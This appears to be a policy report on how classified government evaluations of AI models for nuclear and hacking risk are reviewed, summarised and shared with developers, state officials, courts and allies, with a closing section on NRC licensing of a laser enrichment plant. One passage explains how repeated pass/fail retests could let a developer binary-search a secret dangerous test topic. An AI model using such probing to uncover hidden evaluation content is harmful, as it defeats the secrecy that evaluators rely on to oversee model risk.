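Suppose a scientist at a weapons laboratory tests a model and writes, "With a calculation tool, the model solved problem P, which has held up other countries' programmes." The developer should know this before it releases the model, but both problem P and the fact that it has held anyone up are secret. Before an uncleared engineer or official can read any of the finding, someone in the government has to decide which parts are secret and who may see the rest.

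### Classification review

A finding is first written up as a working paper, which staff mark at the highest classification level it might need. Under the Department of Energy's rules, the paper cannot leave the group that wrote it until a derivative classifier who knows the subject has compared it with the department's classification guides.

The guides deal with facts about weapons and may not cover the abilities of AI models. If no guide or marked source applies, the question goes to the department's Office of Classification. The office has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance covers the information, and 90 days from receipt to rule on anything new. In the meantime, everyone must protect the paper as at least Secret Restricted Data. If the test ended on day 20 of the 30-day period before release, the developer might have to wait until day 110 for the result. Officials could avoid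 this delay by getting rulings on typical findings before any test begins.

Some of the rules favour disclosure. The office may not classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and nobody may use classification to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. General descriptions of how nuclear material is produced are presumed unclassified, while details of the critical steps are presumed secret. A finding that a model explains production well in general terms could therefore probably be released, but not one that identifies the step where the model's help became valuable.

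The kind of secret determines who can approve its release. For Restricted Data, the director of the Energy Department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether to declassify the information itself, jointly with the Defense Department if the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons. For national security information, such as an NSA finding about hacking, the official who classified it can usually decide. A report containing both kinds needs both approvals.

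Usually, though, officials can write a document that leaves out the classified information. A summary meant only for the developer apparently needs just a derivative classifier's review, but one that the developer wants to publish must go to the Office of Classification or an official with delegated authority.

The department's rules suggest putting classified material in an addendum so that the main text can circulate. This is hard to do after the report is written if it is classified as a compilation, for example because the scores reveal something classified only when read together. Staff never mark such a report paragraph by paragraph, so nobody can make an unclassified version by deleting the classified paragraphs. Testers who expect to share a result should plan the shareable part from the start.

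A further complication arises if the developer already has the dangerous answer in its own logs. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a company produced without a government contract as Restricted Data. The decision must be in writing, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register. These requirements soften the "born secret" doctrine somewhat. The notice need not give any details, but if it appeared a week after a well-known model's launch, readers would suspect that it concerned that model.

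### What each route loses

Officials can deliver a finding in at least six ways, but it is unclear which of them the government uses for its hacking tests. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official who announced the completed framework did not immediately explain how the results would be reported.

| Route | What the recipient learns | What is lost |
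|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the model crossed a threshold | By how much, on which tasks and with what certainty |
| Risk level on an agreed scale | Roughly how serious the problem is | What kind of help the model gave |
| Unclassified summary | The substance of the finding | The specific problem and the correct answer |
| List of indicators, or a required fix | What to look for or change | The reason, and so any basis for making exceptions |
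| Classified briefing | Most of the finding | The freedom to tell uncleared colleagues |
| Certificate from the testing agency | That the agency vouches for a conclusion | The evidence that might lead a regulator to disagree |

A pass or fail result without further detail is the easiest finding to release. When the NSA's director designates a "covered frontier model", the developer learns that its model has reached a secret threshold for hacking ability. Engineers can do little with that result, but it can prompt managers to strengthen the model's safeguards.

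A risk level is more useful if the sender and recipient have agreed beforehand what it means. In the federal terrorism alert system in 2012, for example, an "Elevated" alert warned of a credible threat whose timing and target were known only in general terms, and an "Imminent" alert warned of a credible, specific threat that was about to happen. A police chief could act on either without knowing the source. Developers and the NNSA have no comparable public scale for how much an AI model helps with nuclear weapons, so a laboratory's rating of "high" could mean different things to different developers.

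The intelligence agencies have a standard method for writing unclassified or less secret summaries, called tearlines. The name comes from a line across a printed report, below which the reader could tear off the part that was safe to share. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the rules in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), this directive followed a law that Congress passed in 2004. A tearline gives the substance of a secret report without identifying its sources or methods, and its facts and judgements must be consistent with the original. The agency that wrote the report approves the wording. It should generally answer a routine request within seven days and one about an imminent threat within 24 hours. If it refuses, it must justify the refusal, which can be appealed.

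A tearline for the scientist's sentence might read: "With a calculation tool, the model gave accurate help on an engineering problem relevant to weapons production. Without the tool, it failed." This omits problem P but keeps the fact that the tool made the difference, which is probably the most useful information for the developer's engineers. The consistency rule would also stop an official from changing "serious" to "some concern" to avoid conflict with a company.

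The directive binds only intelligence agencies, which include the NSA but not CAISI, and the results of a model test may not count as an intelligence report. The NNSA and CAISI could still copy the method, as well as the duty to tell recipients promptly when the agency changes its mind about a source's credibility. In AI testing, the equivalent would be telling the developer that a grader had made a mistake or that the laboratory had tested the wrong version of the model.

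Engineers can act on indicators and required fixes, as Anthropic's did with the NNSA's list for its nuclear classifier. For software flaws, the fix may be a patch. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to confirm flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it in the coming budget year. A patch also reveals part of the secret, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

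### Clearing a company and its staff

Under the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993, a developer that wants a classified briefing needs a facility clearance in addition to an employee with a clearance. The facility clearance applies to the company as well as its buildings. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company for a particular piece of work. The company's most senior manager and its security officer also need clearances at the same level as the facility clearance. The Defense Department runs the programme for most companies, but the Department of Energy is responsible for access to its Restricted Data.

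Officials also examine foreign ownership, control or influence. A board resolution may be enough for a small foreign stake. A foreign owner with real power may have to transfer its voting rights to cleared American citizens or accept limits on its role. If the owner keeps a direct say in the business, the company generally needs a finding that access serves the national interest before it can see Top Secret information or Restricted Data, although Congress has exempted some companies from close allies. A foreign-owned developer could therefore be eligible for a Secret briefing about hacking but not for one about nuclear weapons.

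Staff citizenship is a more common obstacle. Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. An agency can occasionally give a foreign specialist limited access, but not to Restricted Data. Frontier developers recruit worldwide, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the person who best understands a fault may be ineligible to hear about it.

An export-control order may even cut off a developer's foreign staff from a model, so the developer might have to repair it without some of the people who built it. The export controls of June 2026 covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Under American law, letting a foreign employee use controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude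 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that this could also apply to indirect use, such as an internal tool that sends an employee's requests to the model.

### Repairing a fault that nobody may describe

A cleared executive can order a delay after a briefing but can't explain it to the engineers. The Fable 5 affair showed that they need a description of the fault. On 12 June the government telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Commerce Department sent the formal letter that evening, an official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter also lacked specifics and that the government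 had so far given only verbal evidence.

Anthropic was able to review the Amazon report, which it believed was the basis for the order. The report allowed it to reproduce the behaviour and train its new classifier. If the report had been classified, Anthropic might have had to look for the fault without it, or block far more than necessary.

The simplest fix is for the developer to block more questions than necessary. Suppose a laboratory knows that 10 of the 1,000 kinds of question in a subject are dangerous. If it names only the subject, a cautious developer will block all 1,000, including 990 harmless ones. If it supplies an indicator that narrows them to 50, the developer will block only 40 harmless ones, but anyone who sees the indicator will learn that the dangerous kinds are among those 50.

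The developer could instead change the model, send it back and ask whether it passes now. This looks safe because the laboratory says only yes or no. But suppose the model fails because of one dangerous topic out of 1,024. The developer could block half of the topics and ask for a new test, then do the same with whichever half contained the problem. Each answer halves the number of possibilities, and since

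2^10 = 1,024

ten tests would identify the topic. A developer need not be trying to discover the secret for this to happen, because engineers routinely look for faults this way. The laboratory may therefore have to limit the number of retests or give one verdict on several faults at once, and both make the repair slower.

The laboratory can also write a harmless problem that draws on the same ability. The engineers work on that problem, and the laboratory then tests the repaired model on the real problem. The repair may work only on the substitute, so the final test still has to take place in secret.

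A contractor with a clearance could also apply the classified information on the developer's behalf. One precedent is Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a programme expanded by a presidential order in February 2013 (White House, 2013). The government gives classified information about cyber threats to eligible infrastructure companies, or to commercial providers that protect them. A provider can use this information to filter a customer's internet traffic without showing it to the customer. In AI, a contractor could run a secret nuclear filter on conversations that the developer's ordinary classifier had already flagged, so no uncleared engineer would have to see the filter. But users' conversations would then pass through a facility that works with government secrets. Anthropic avoided something close to this by testing its classifier on synthetic prompts. Users could also learn something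 about the filter by noticing what it blocked.

### What auditors found about cyber warnings

The US government has long tried to turn secret knowledge of cyber threats into warnings that companies can use. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a small survey of companies in critical industries. About 98% expected timely, usable warnings from the government, but only 27% said they were receiving them to a great or moderate extent.

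Enhanced Cybersecurity Services tried to improve how the government shares threat indicators with companies. In 2014 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that companies were slow to join and that staff reviewed the indicators by hand, which made their quality inconsistent. Manual review would also be a bottleneck in classification review of AI findings, though there would be far fewer items to review.

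The department later built a system that automatically sends unclassified indicators, such as suspicious internet addresses. It was faster, but in 2022 the inspector general reported that most of the indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them. A second report in 2024 found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and the number of participants from 304 to 135. One cause was that a federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns.

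The comparison with AI is imperfect. The government deals with only a few frontier developers and can telephone each of them, so timeliness may be less of a problem. The missing context is more worrying. A network engineer can block an unexplained suspicious address with little disruption, but an AI engineer who gets an unexplained indicator has to decide how much legitimate science to block along with it. The NNSA and Anthropic handled this by revising the classifier together over several rounds, which suggests that a list of indicators works best when the two sides go on to discuss it.

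### Acting on a conclusion without its grounds

No federal agency licenses frontier models, so civilian regulators' use of classified findings is still partly hypothetical. But the Commerce Department can restrict exports of a model, other agencies decide whether to buy it, and two states have passed laws on frontier AI. An official without a clearance may read and use an unclassified conclusion, but using it becomes difficult if the developer objects.

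Federal agencies normally have to give a reason when they refuse an application, and courts can overturn decisions that lack a reasoned explanation. "The NNSA has certified that this model exceeds the threshold" is a reason, but it explains little. An agency can also rely on another agency's expertise. In a 2006 case about a hydroelectric project in Washington State, a federal appeals court accepted that the energy regulator could rely on wildlife agencies' opinions, as long as it did not adopt them blindly.

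An official who doesn't want to rely blindly on a certificate can ask questions with unclassified answers, such as which version of the model the laboratory tested, with which tools and safeguards, how often the test misses a dangerous model, and what change to the model would make the result out of date. Without the answers, the official is effectively leaving the decision to the testing agency. A certificate that included them would let the official check whether the finding applies to the product in question, though not whether the finding is correct.

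Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual rules that require agencies to give reasons and let courts review their decisions. This may be partly why the Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 with so little explanation. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

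Secrecy also makes it hard to show that officials treat companies equally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic got an order over Fable 5 but OpenAI got only a request over GPT-5.6. The difference may have been justified, for instance because Anthropic's models were already on the market and OpenAI's was not. But neither company could check whether officials had judged the two by the same standard. A testing agency could at least certify that it had used the same test and threshold for both, without revealing any of the questions.

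A developer's right to challenge a secret finding is limited. The best-known precedent concerns Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama ordered in 2012 to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence against it, but not the classified evidence. If courts treated an AI developer the same way, it could argue that the laboratory had tested an old version or that new safeguards had fixed the weakness it found, but not that a classified test problem was easy, because it would not know what the problem was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this difficulty by using cleared staff and closed hearings.

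The government's existing appeal procedures do not fill the gap. By its own terms, the president's 2026 order on AI testing creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue under it over a wrong designation. Under Department of Energy rules, anyone with access to Restricted Data can challenge its classification and is supposed to get a first response within 60 days. But this challenge is about whether the information should be secret, not whether the scientists graded the model correctly. People without access can only propose declassification, and they have to describe the information in question.

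Companies may respond by cooperating less. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, an anonymous legal expert asked why a developer would volunteer for government testing if it thought the results were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. The Fable 5 order was not based on a government test, but the worry applies at least as much to a test whose results the company cannot see.

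### State officials in California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and any third-party involvement. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with nuclear weapons. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*.

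The law lets a developer redact its published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it as far as those concerns permit, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. But a redaction can itself reveal information. If a developer that had never redacted its nuclear section suddenly did so, citing national security, readers would suspect that its model had failed a test.

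SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could struggle to comply if its cleared executive learns in a briefing that the model gives serious help with weapons, while its uncleared safety team, working from public tests, is about to publish a report that finds no such ability. The executive may not reveal the finding to correct the report, but leaving the report unchanged could mislead the public. The safest course is probably to remove the reassuring sentence and cite national security, or to delay both the report and the model. An agreed unclassified summary would spare the company this choice.

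Under SB 53, California officials may share developers' reports of critical safety incidents with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Federal agencies have no duty to send test results to the state, and a state could not impose one on them.

Federal agencies can voluntarily share classified findings under the White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010), which set up a programme for doing so with state, local and tribal officials and the private sector. A federal agency has to sponsor each person's clearance, which normally goes no higher than Secret. Governors can get access without a background investigation once they sign a nondisclosure agreement, but they cannot extend it to their staff. The order expressly includes emergency management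 personnel, so the staff who handle SB 53 reports in California should be eligible.

The programme covers national security information but does not change the Atomic Energy Act's separate rules. A California official could therefore receive a Secret finding about a model's hacking abilities but would need a Department of Energy clearance to see one containing Restricted Data. The information also stays under federal control, and state disclosure laws do not apply to it. The official could not cite it in a public enforcement case, but could use it to decide which developer to question first and then look for unclassified evidence. The developer might never learn why the state became interested.

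New York's position is less clear. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have let state officials see a developer's safety protocol with redactions only where federal law required them. Officials would have seen the company's trade secrets but no classified findings. The amended law puts a new AI office in the Department of Financial Services. Financial regulators are not among the professions listed in the 2010 order, although the head of the office might qualify as an appointed state official.

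Neither state's law appears to require a developer to obtain a classified test or to publish the government's findings. In California, a developer could presumably describe third-party involvement by naming CAISI and the areas it tested, much as Anthropic had already done for Claude Opus 4.5, and leave out what CAISI found.

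## What the public, courts and foreign regulators can learn

Outsiders learn about government tests of AI models mainly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Developers usually name the government testers without giving their findings. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations. It added that the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, which limits what Anthropic could publish.

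### System cards and government reports

Nuclear risk has since become less visible in Anthropic's cards. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the heading in the September card for Mythos 5.1 no longer included radiological and nuclear risks.

The chemical and biological part of the September card shows how much a company can disclose about a dangerous subject. Anthropic published the scale experts used to rate the model's help, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. Readers can see how much the graders disagreed and trust the result less, but they can't do the same for the NNSA's tests.

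Even the detailed cards leave gaps. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic did not explain what biology score would have crossed its next threshold. An earlier Mowshowitz review, *Claude Opus 4.5*, found that Google's short card for Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned tests without giving the results, and that Anthropic's 150-page card did so in several places. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, compared the three companies' reporting in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but it assessed the documents, not the models.

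Hacking is the main exception. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Three months later, UK AISI published its own network test of the model, so readers could compare the company's rating with a government's evidence.

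CAISI publishes less. In September 2025 it released a detailed evaluation of models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had already made public. The public learns about its work on unreleased American models mostly from the developers. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. It did not say how many of those hours were the government's.

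### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

The public knows more about a secret finding in cryptography, although it came from the companies' own tests rather than a classified evaluation. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected systems in use. The next discoveries did affect systems in use, so the companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

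| Date | Who spoke | What they disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use | The companies and the algorithms |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies | They supported a faster move to new standards | Any mention of a discovery |
| 3 December | British cyber officials | The discovery was real but posed no immediate threat | The algorithms |
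| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics | The algorithms, the methods and the exact dates |

The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The agency's existing plan already set them a deadline of 1 January, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that British and Australian agencies joined the call. Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the eight companies behind Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the United States had briefed the British agency, which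 judged the finding new and valid.

The two discoverers said in the statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), that the newer US standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop such attacks. Both had planned to finish switching their own systems in several years' time, but now aimed for the first half of 2027.

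### Acting on a warning without the finding

People could act on the warning without knowing which algorithm was weak, because the remedy was to adopt new standards that already existed. The NSA also told operators to list every place where their systems depend on cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026), which also didn't require knowing the secret. The Five Eyes warning in June was much harder to act on. The agencies named no AI company and asked leaders to reassess long-standing trade-offs, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. A warning that a model helps with nuclear weapons would be more like the June one, because the public would have nothing to replace.

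Secrecy still makes the response less efficient. Suppose a bank has 600 systems that use elliptic-curve cryptography and 400 that use RSA, another common method, and can upgrade 100 a month. If only elliptic-curve cryptography were weak and the bank knew it, it could fix every exposed system in six months. If the bank didn't know and upgraded systems in random order, about 240 of the 600 would still be exposed by then.

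Outsiders therefore tried to guess the algorithm. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected several reactions. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. These accounts are compatible if Prince was being cautious, but each would have led an engineer to a different conclusion about what to replace first.

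The price of Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove ownership, fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit, a cryptocurrency news site. Within hours of the NSA's warning, four wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure address types. CoinDesk attributed the renewed fear to quantum computers, although the NSA had also pointed to discoveries by AI companies. Anyone briefed in advance could have profited from the fall, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

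### Information requests and state secrets

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records, but four of the law's exemptions could cover most of an AI test:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires the agency to withhold, such as Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act.
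- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which probably includes much of what developers give CAISI.
- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, such as a draft assessment.

The agency must still release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. A request for a test's questions would almost certainly fail, but a request for the number of tests, their dates and their cost has a better chance. An agency can also refuse even to confirm that records exist if confirming it would reveal a secret. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA would not discuss in the 1970s.

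A requester who sues can ask the judge to read the disputed records in private. In 1973, in a case about documents on an underground nuclear test in Alaska, the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not do this with classified records. Congress changed the law the next year to allow it. Judges still usually accept an agency's sworn explanation for withholding records, partly because they lack the expertise to contradict a weapons scientist.

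In Britain, people can send requests to UK AISI too. Information that came from GCHQ, including the NCSC, is exempt whether or not its release would do harm.

The state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of a lawsuit altogether. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in 1953, after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and the judge must decide whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. If the danger is clear enough from the circumstances, the judge is not supposed to insist on reading the document, even in private. The judges in the 1953 case never read the accident report. When it became public decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment on board but did describe maintenance failures.

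### If a secret result blocked a product

A developer would probably negotiate before going to court. When export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic negotiated and had the controls lifted in 18 days. Access began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind, so a quick legal challenge would have had no precedent to rely on.

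The developer could also ask for an unclassified summary or send someone with a clearance to a briefing. Anthropic has an advantage here unless the finding contains Restricted Data. It obtained a Top Secret facility clearance from the Defense Department after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

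That order, in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, shows what a judge can do when the government's reasons are open to examination. Judge Rita Lin found that the whole rationale for calling the company a security risk was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also retreated from its claim that Anthropic kept hidden access to models on national security systems. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and should have given it a chance to respond first. If the government's case had rested on a secret test, she might have read the result in private, but Anthropic could probably have answered only the unclassified part, as in the Ralls case.

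The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law. Companies have 60 days to challenge a designation under that law and must file directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic therefore had to file there separately (Anthropic, 2026), and it lost in September. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. So a developer could win in one court and remain blocked because of a ruling in another.

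How long a court takes may matter more to a developer than what the law says. Anthropic got a preliminary injunction four weeks after the first Pentagon action and Lin's final ruling after six months. It released Fable 5.1 only twelve weeks after Fable 5, so if a developer had to wait for a final ruling, the model it won the right to sell could already be obsolete.

### Allies and the European Union

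Britain has the best access to American nuclear secrets of any foreign country. A 1958 mutual defence agreement allows the two governments to exchange some Restricted Data, including information on weapon design and on potential enemies' nuclear capabilities. They had to renew parts of the agreement periodically until 2024, when they removed the expiry date. An NNSA finding that a model could speed up a hostile state's weapons programme would plausibly qualify for exchange.

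A US result shared under the agreement would presumably go to British defence officials or the Atomic Weapons Establishment, not automatically to UK AISI. The agreement permits exchanges but does not require the United States to share any particular result, and its rules on passing information to third countries would prevent Britain from forwarding a result to the European Union.

The EU has more legal power over developers than Britain but less access to nuclear secrets. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. A 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States protects classified information that they choose to exchange, but it gives the AI Office no right to demand any. Restricted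 Data requires a separate arrangement under the Atomic Energy Act.

The Office could instead ask the developer. The Mythos 5.1 card names an Irish company as the legal provider of Anthropic's models in Europe, and the Office can require information from that company. But the developer may have received only high-level metrics from the NNSA, and American law would forbid it to hand over anything classified. The Office's best alternative is to run its own test with French help. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons and scientists who design them, but it would have its own reasons to keep the answers secret.

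Export controls could also hinder foreign regulators. The June order against Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) described it, would have barred the Office's staff from using the model because they are foreigners.

### How much to publish

The best argument for publishing less is that even a vague announcement helps attackers, because knowing that a weakness exists gives them a reason to keep looking. Each reassurance narrows the search. The joint statement ruled out the post-quantum standards and any link to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, another branch of cryptography, while the Financial Times report ruled out a break of RSA-2048. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her warning supports doing the research, but if adversaries are already close, it is also a reason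 to give defenders more detail sooner.

The main argument for publishing more is that outsiders can find mistakes. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about the July attacks, describes the attack on HAWK as very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. The AES result is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof depends on people having stated the theorem correctly.

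Cryptographers can sometimes check a secret attack too. An outsider could create a new key and challenge the companies to forge a message with it. A correct forgery would prove that the attack works without revealing how. The test would still reveal which algorithm is weak, and it would not work for an attack that is too slow to carry out in practice. The companies could also publish a cryptographic hash of their full findings now and the findings once most systems have switched algorithms. Readers could then confirm that nobody had altered the findings.

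Nuclear testers cannot offer such a demonstration, and they may never be able to publish their findings. They could still publish how many models they tested, which versions, and what kinds of test they ran. If they did so for each launch, readers might link a model's delay to a bad result. Publishing the figures for all developers together twice a year would make that much harder.

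## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses classified technology

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent US agency that licenses civilian nuclear facilities, sometimes approves machinery that it is not allowed to describe in public. On 30 November 2026 it licensed Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) to build and run a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, that will enrich uranium with lasers. Outsiders can read about the plant's waste, earthquake risk and owners, but not about the details of how the laser process works. The NRC has been making public decisions on partly secret evidence in applications like this since the 1990s.

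### Why a fuel plant contains weapons secrets

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors use for energy, and most commercial reactors need fuel with 3–5%, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). Weapons generally use about 90%. A plant that can enrich uranium for reactors can in principle enrich it for weapons by repeating the same process, and more than half of the work needed to reach the weapons level is done by the time the uranium is ready for a reactor.

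Today's commercial plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by their slight difference in mass. A laser plant uses light of a precise wavelength to excite only one isotope, which can then be separated from the rest. These principles are public, but the designs of modern centrifuges and of GLE's laser process are Restricted Data, because the Atomic Energy Act puts information about producing enriched uranium in that category.

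### What the Department of Energy decides

The Department of Energy has authority over Restricted Data, while the NRC is the only agency that can license an enrichment plant. The two agencies share a classification guide for Paducah, according to the Federal Register notice that opened the case (2026). The guide is Secret Restricted Data, so the public cannot see which facts about the process are secret. Opponents also could not ask the licensing judges to reconsider a classification decision.

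| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Is a fact about the laser process secret? | Classification officials at the Department of Energy, the NRC or both |
| May this person see it? | The NRC |
| May this building hold it? | The NRC |
| Is the plant safe and secure enough to license? | The NRC |
| May the company buy the government's leftover uranium? | The Department of Energy |

The division is useful because the department is not neutral about the plant. It has helped fund GLE's project and, in 2016, agreed to supply the company with 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium, according to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026). The NRC has no stake in that deal, although its chairman welcomed the licence as evidence of the agency's commitment to "enabling" new fuel technologies.

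### From application to inspection

An applicant splits its application into a public part, available on the NRC's website, and classified parts, sent through approved channels. GLE also submitted its application in stages, sending its first environmental report in December 2024 and its safety analysis in June 2025. The NRC accepted the application for review that August but gave GLE until 1 March 2026 to explain how it would protect classified material and equipment, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). Orano, a French-owned company that wants to build a centrifuge plant in Tennessee, got a similar extension, according to an NRC order. Reviewers can therefore be months into the safety analysis before they see the full security plan.

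Anyone who needs to see the classified parts must have an access authorisation, the NRC's term for a clearance, under Part 25 of its regulations. This applies equally to NRC staff, the company's engineers, and opponents and their lawyers and witnesses. The place where they keep the documents needs a separate facility clearance under Part 95.

This clearance is separate from the permission to handle uranium. At its test facility in Wilmington, North Carolina, GLE holds the facility clearance itself, but its operations and safety programme come under the licence of another company, Global Nuclear Fuel, according to an NRC notice.

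Foreign ownership needs its own review. Silex Systems of Australia owns 51% of GLE, and Cameco of Canada owns the other 49%. This did not disqualify GLE from a licence, because the legal test for an enrichment plant like this one is whether the licence would be "inimical to the common defense and security". In a review of USEC, the American enrichment company privatised in 1998, the NRC (1998) looked at which managers were not US citizens, whether foreigners could control appointments, and where the company got its contracts and money.

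NRC staff with security clearances then examine the design, including the classified parts. Their safety evaluation report for a centrifuge plant in New Mexico covered normal operation and accidents, the protection of nuclear material and classified matter, and the company's finances, according to the NRC. Much of this review does not depend on the classified details. For example, uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process, reacts with moist air to form a toxic gas, and engineers can calculate how far a leak would spread without knowing how the centrifuges work.

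The public version of such a report gives the staff's conclusions on each subject but omits protected details. For example, it can include the staff's finding that the plan for protecting secrets is adequate, but not where guards will be posted.

The NRC inspects a plant after licensing it. The New Mexico plant got its licence in June 2006, and in early 2010 the NRC was still inspecting whether it was ready to operate. According to an NRC inspection report, inspectors at an older enrichment plant in Ohio examined lock combinations, staff security training, the programme for controlling foreign influence, and the containers, vaults and cages that held classified material.

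### Rules for secret evidence

Disputes over a licence go to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, whose panels usually combine lawyers and scientists. Part 2, Subpart I of the NRC's regulations governs how the judges handle classified evidence. Its basic principle is that everyone should avoid using such evidence where practicable. A party that expects to need it must give notice of its subject, its classification level and why it matters. The judges can then rearrange or suspend the hearing while opponents apply for clearances.

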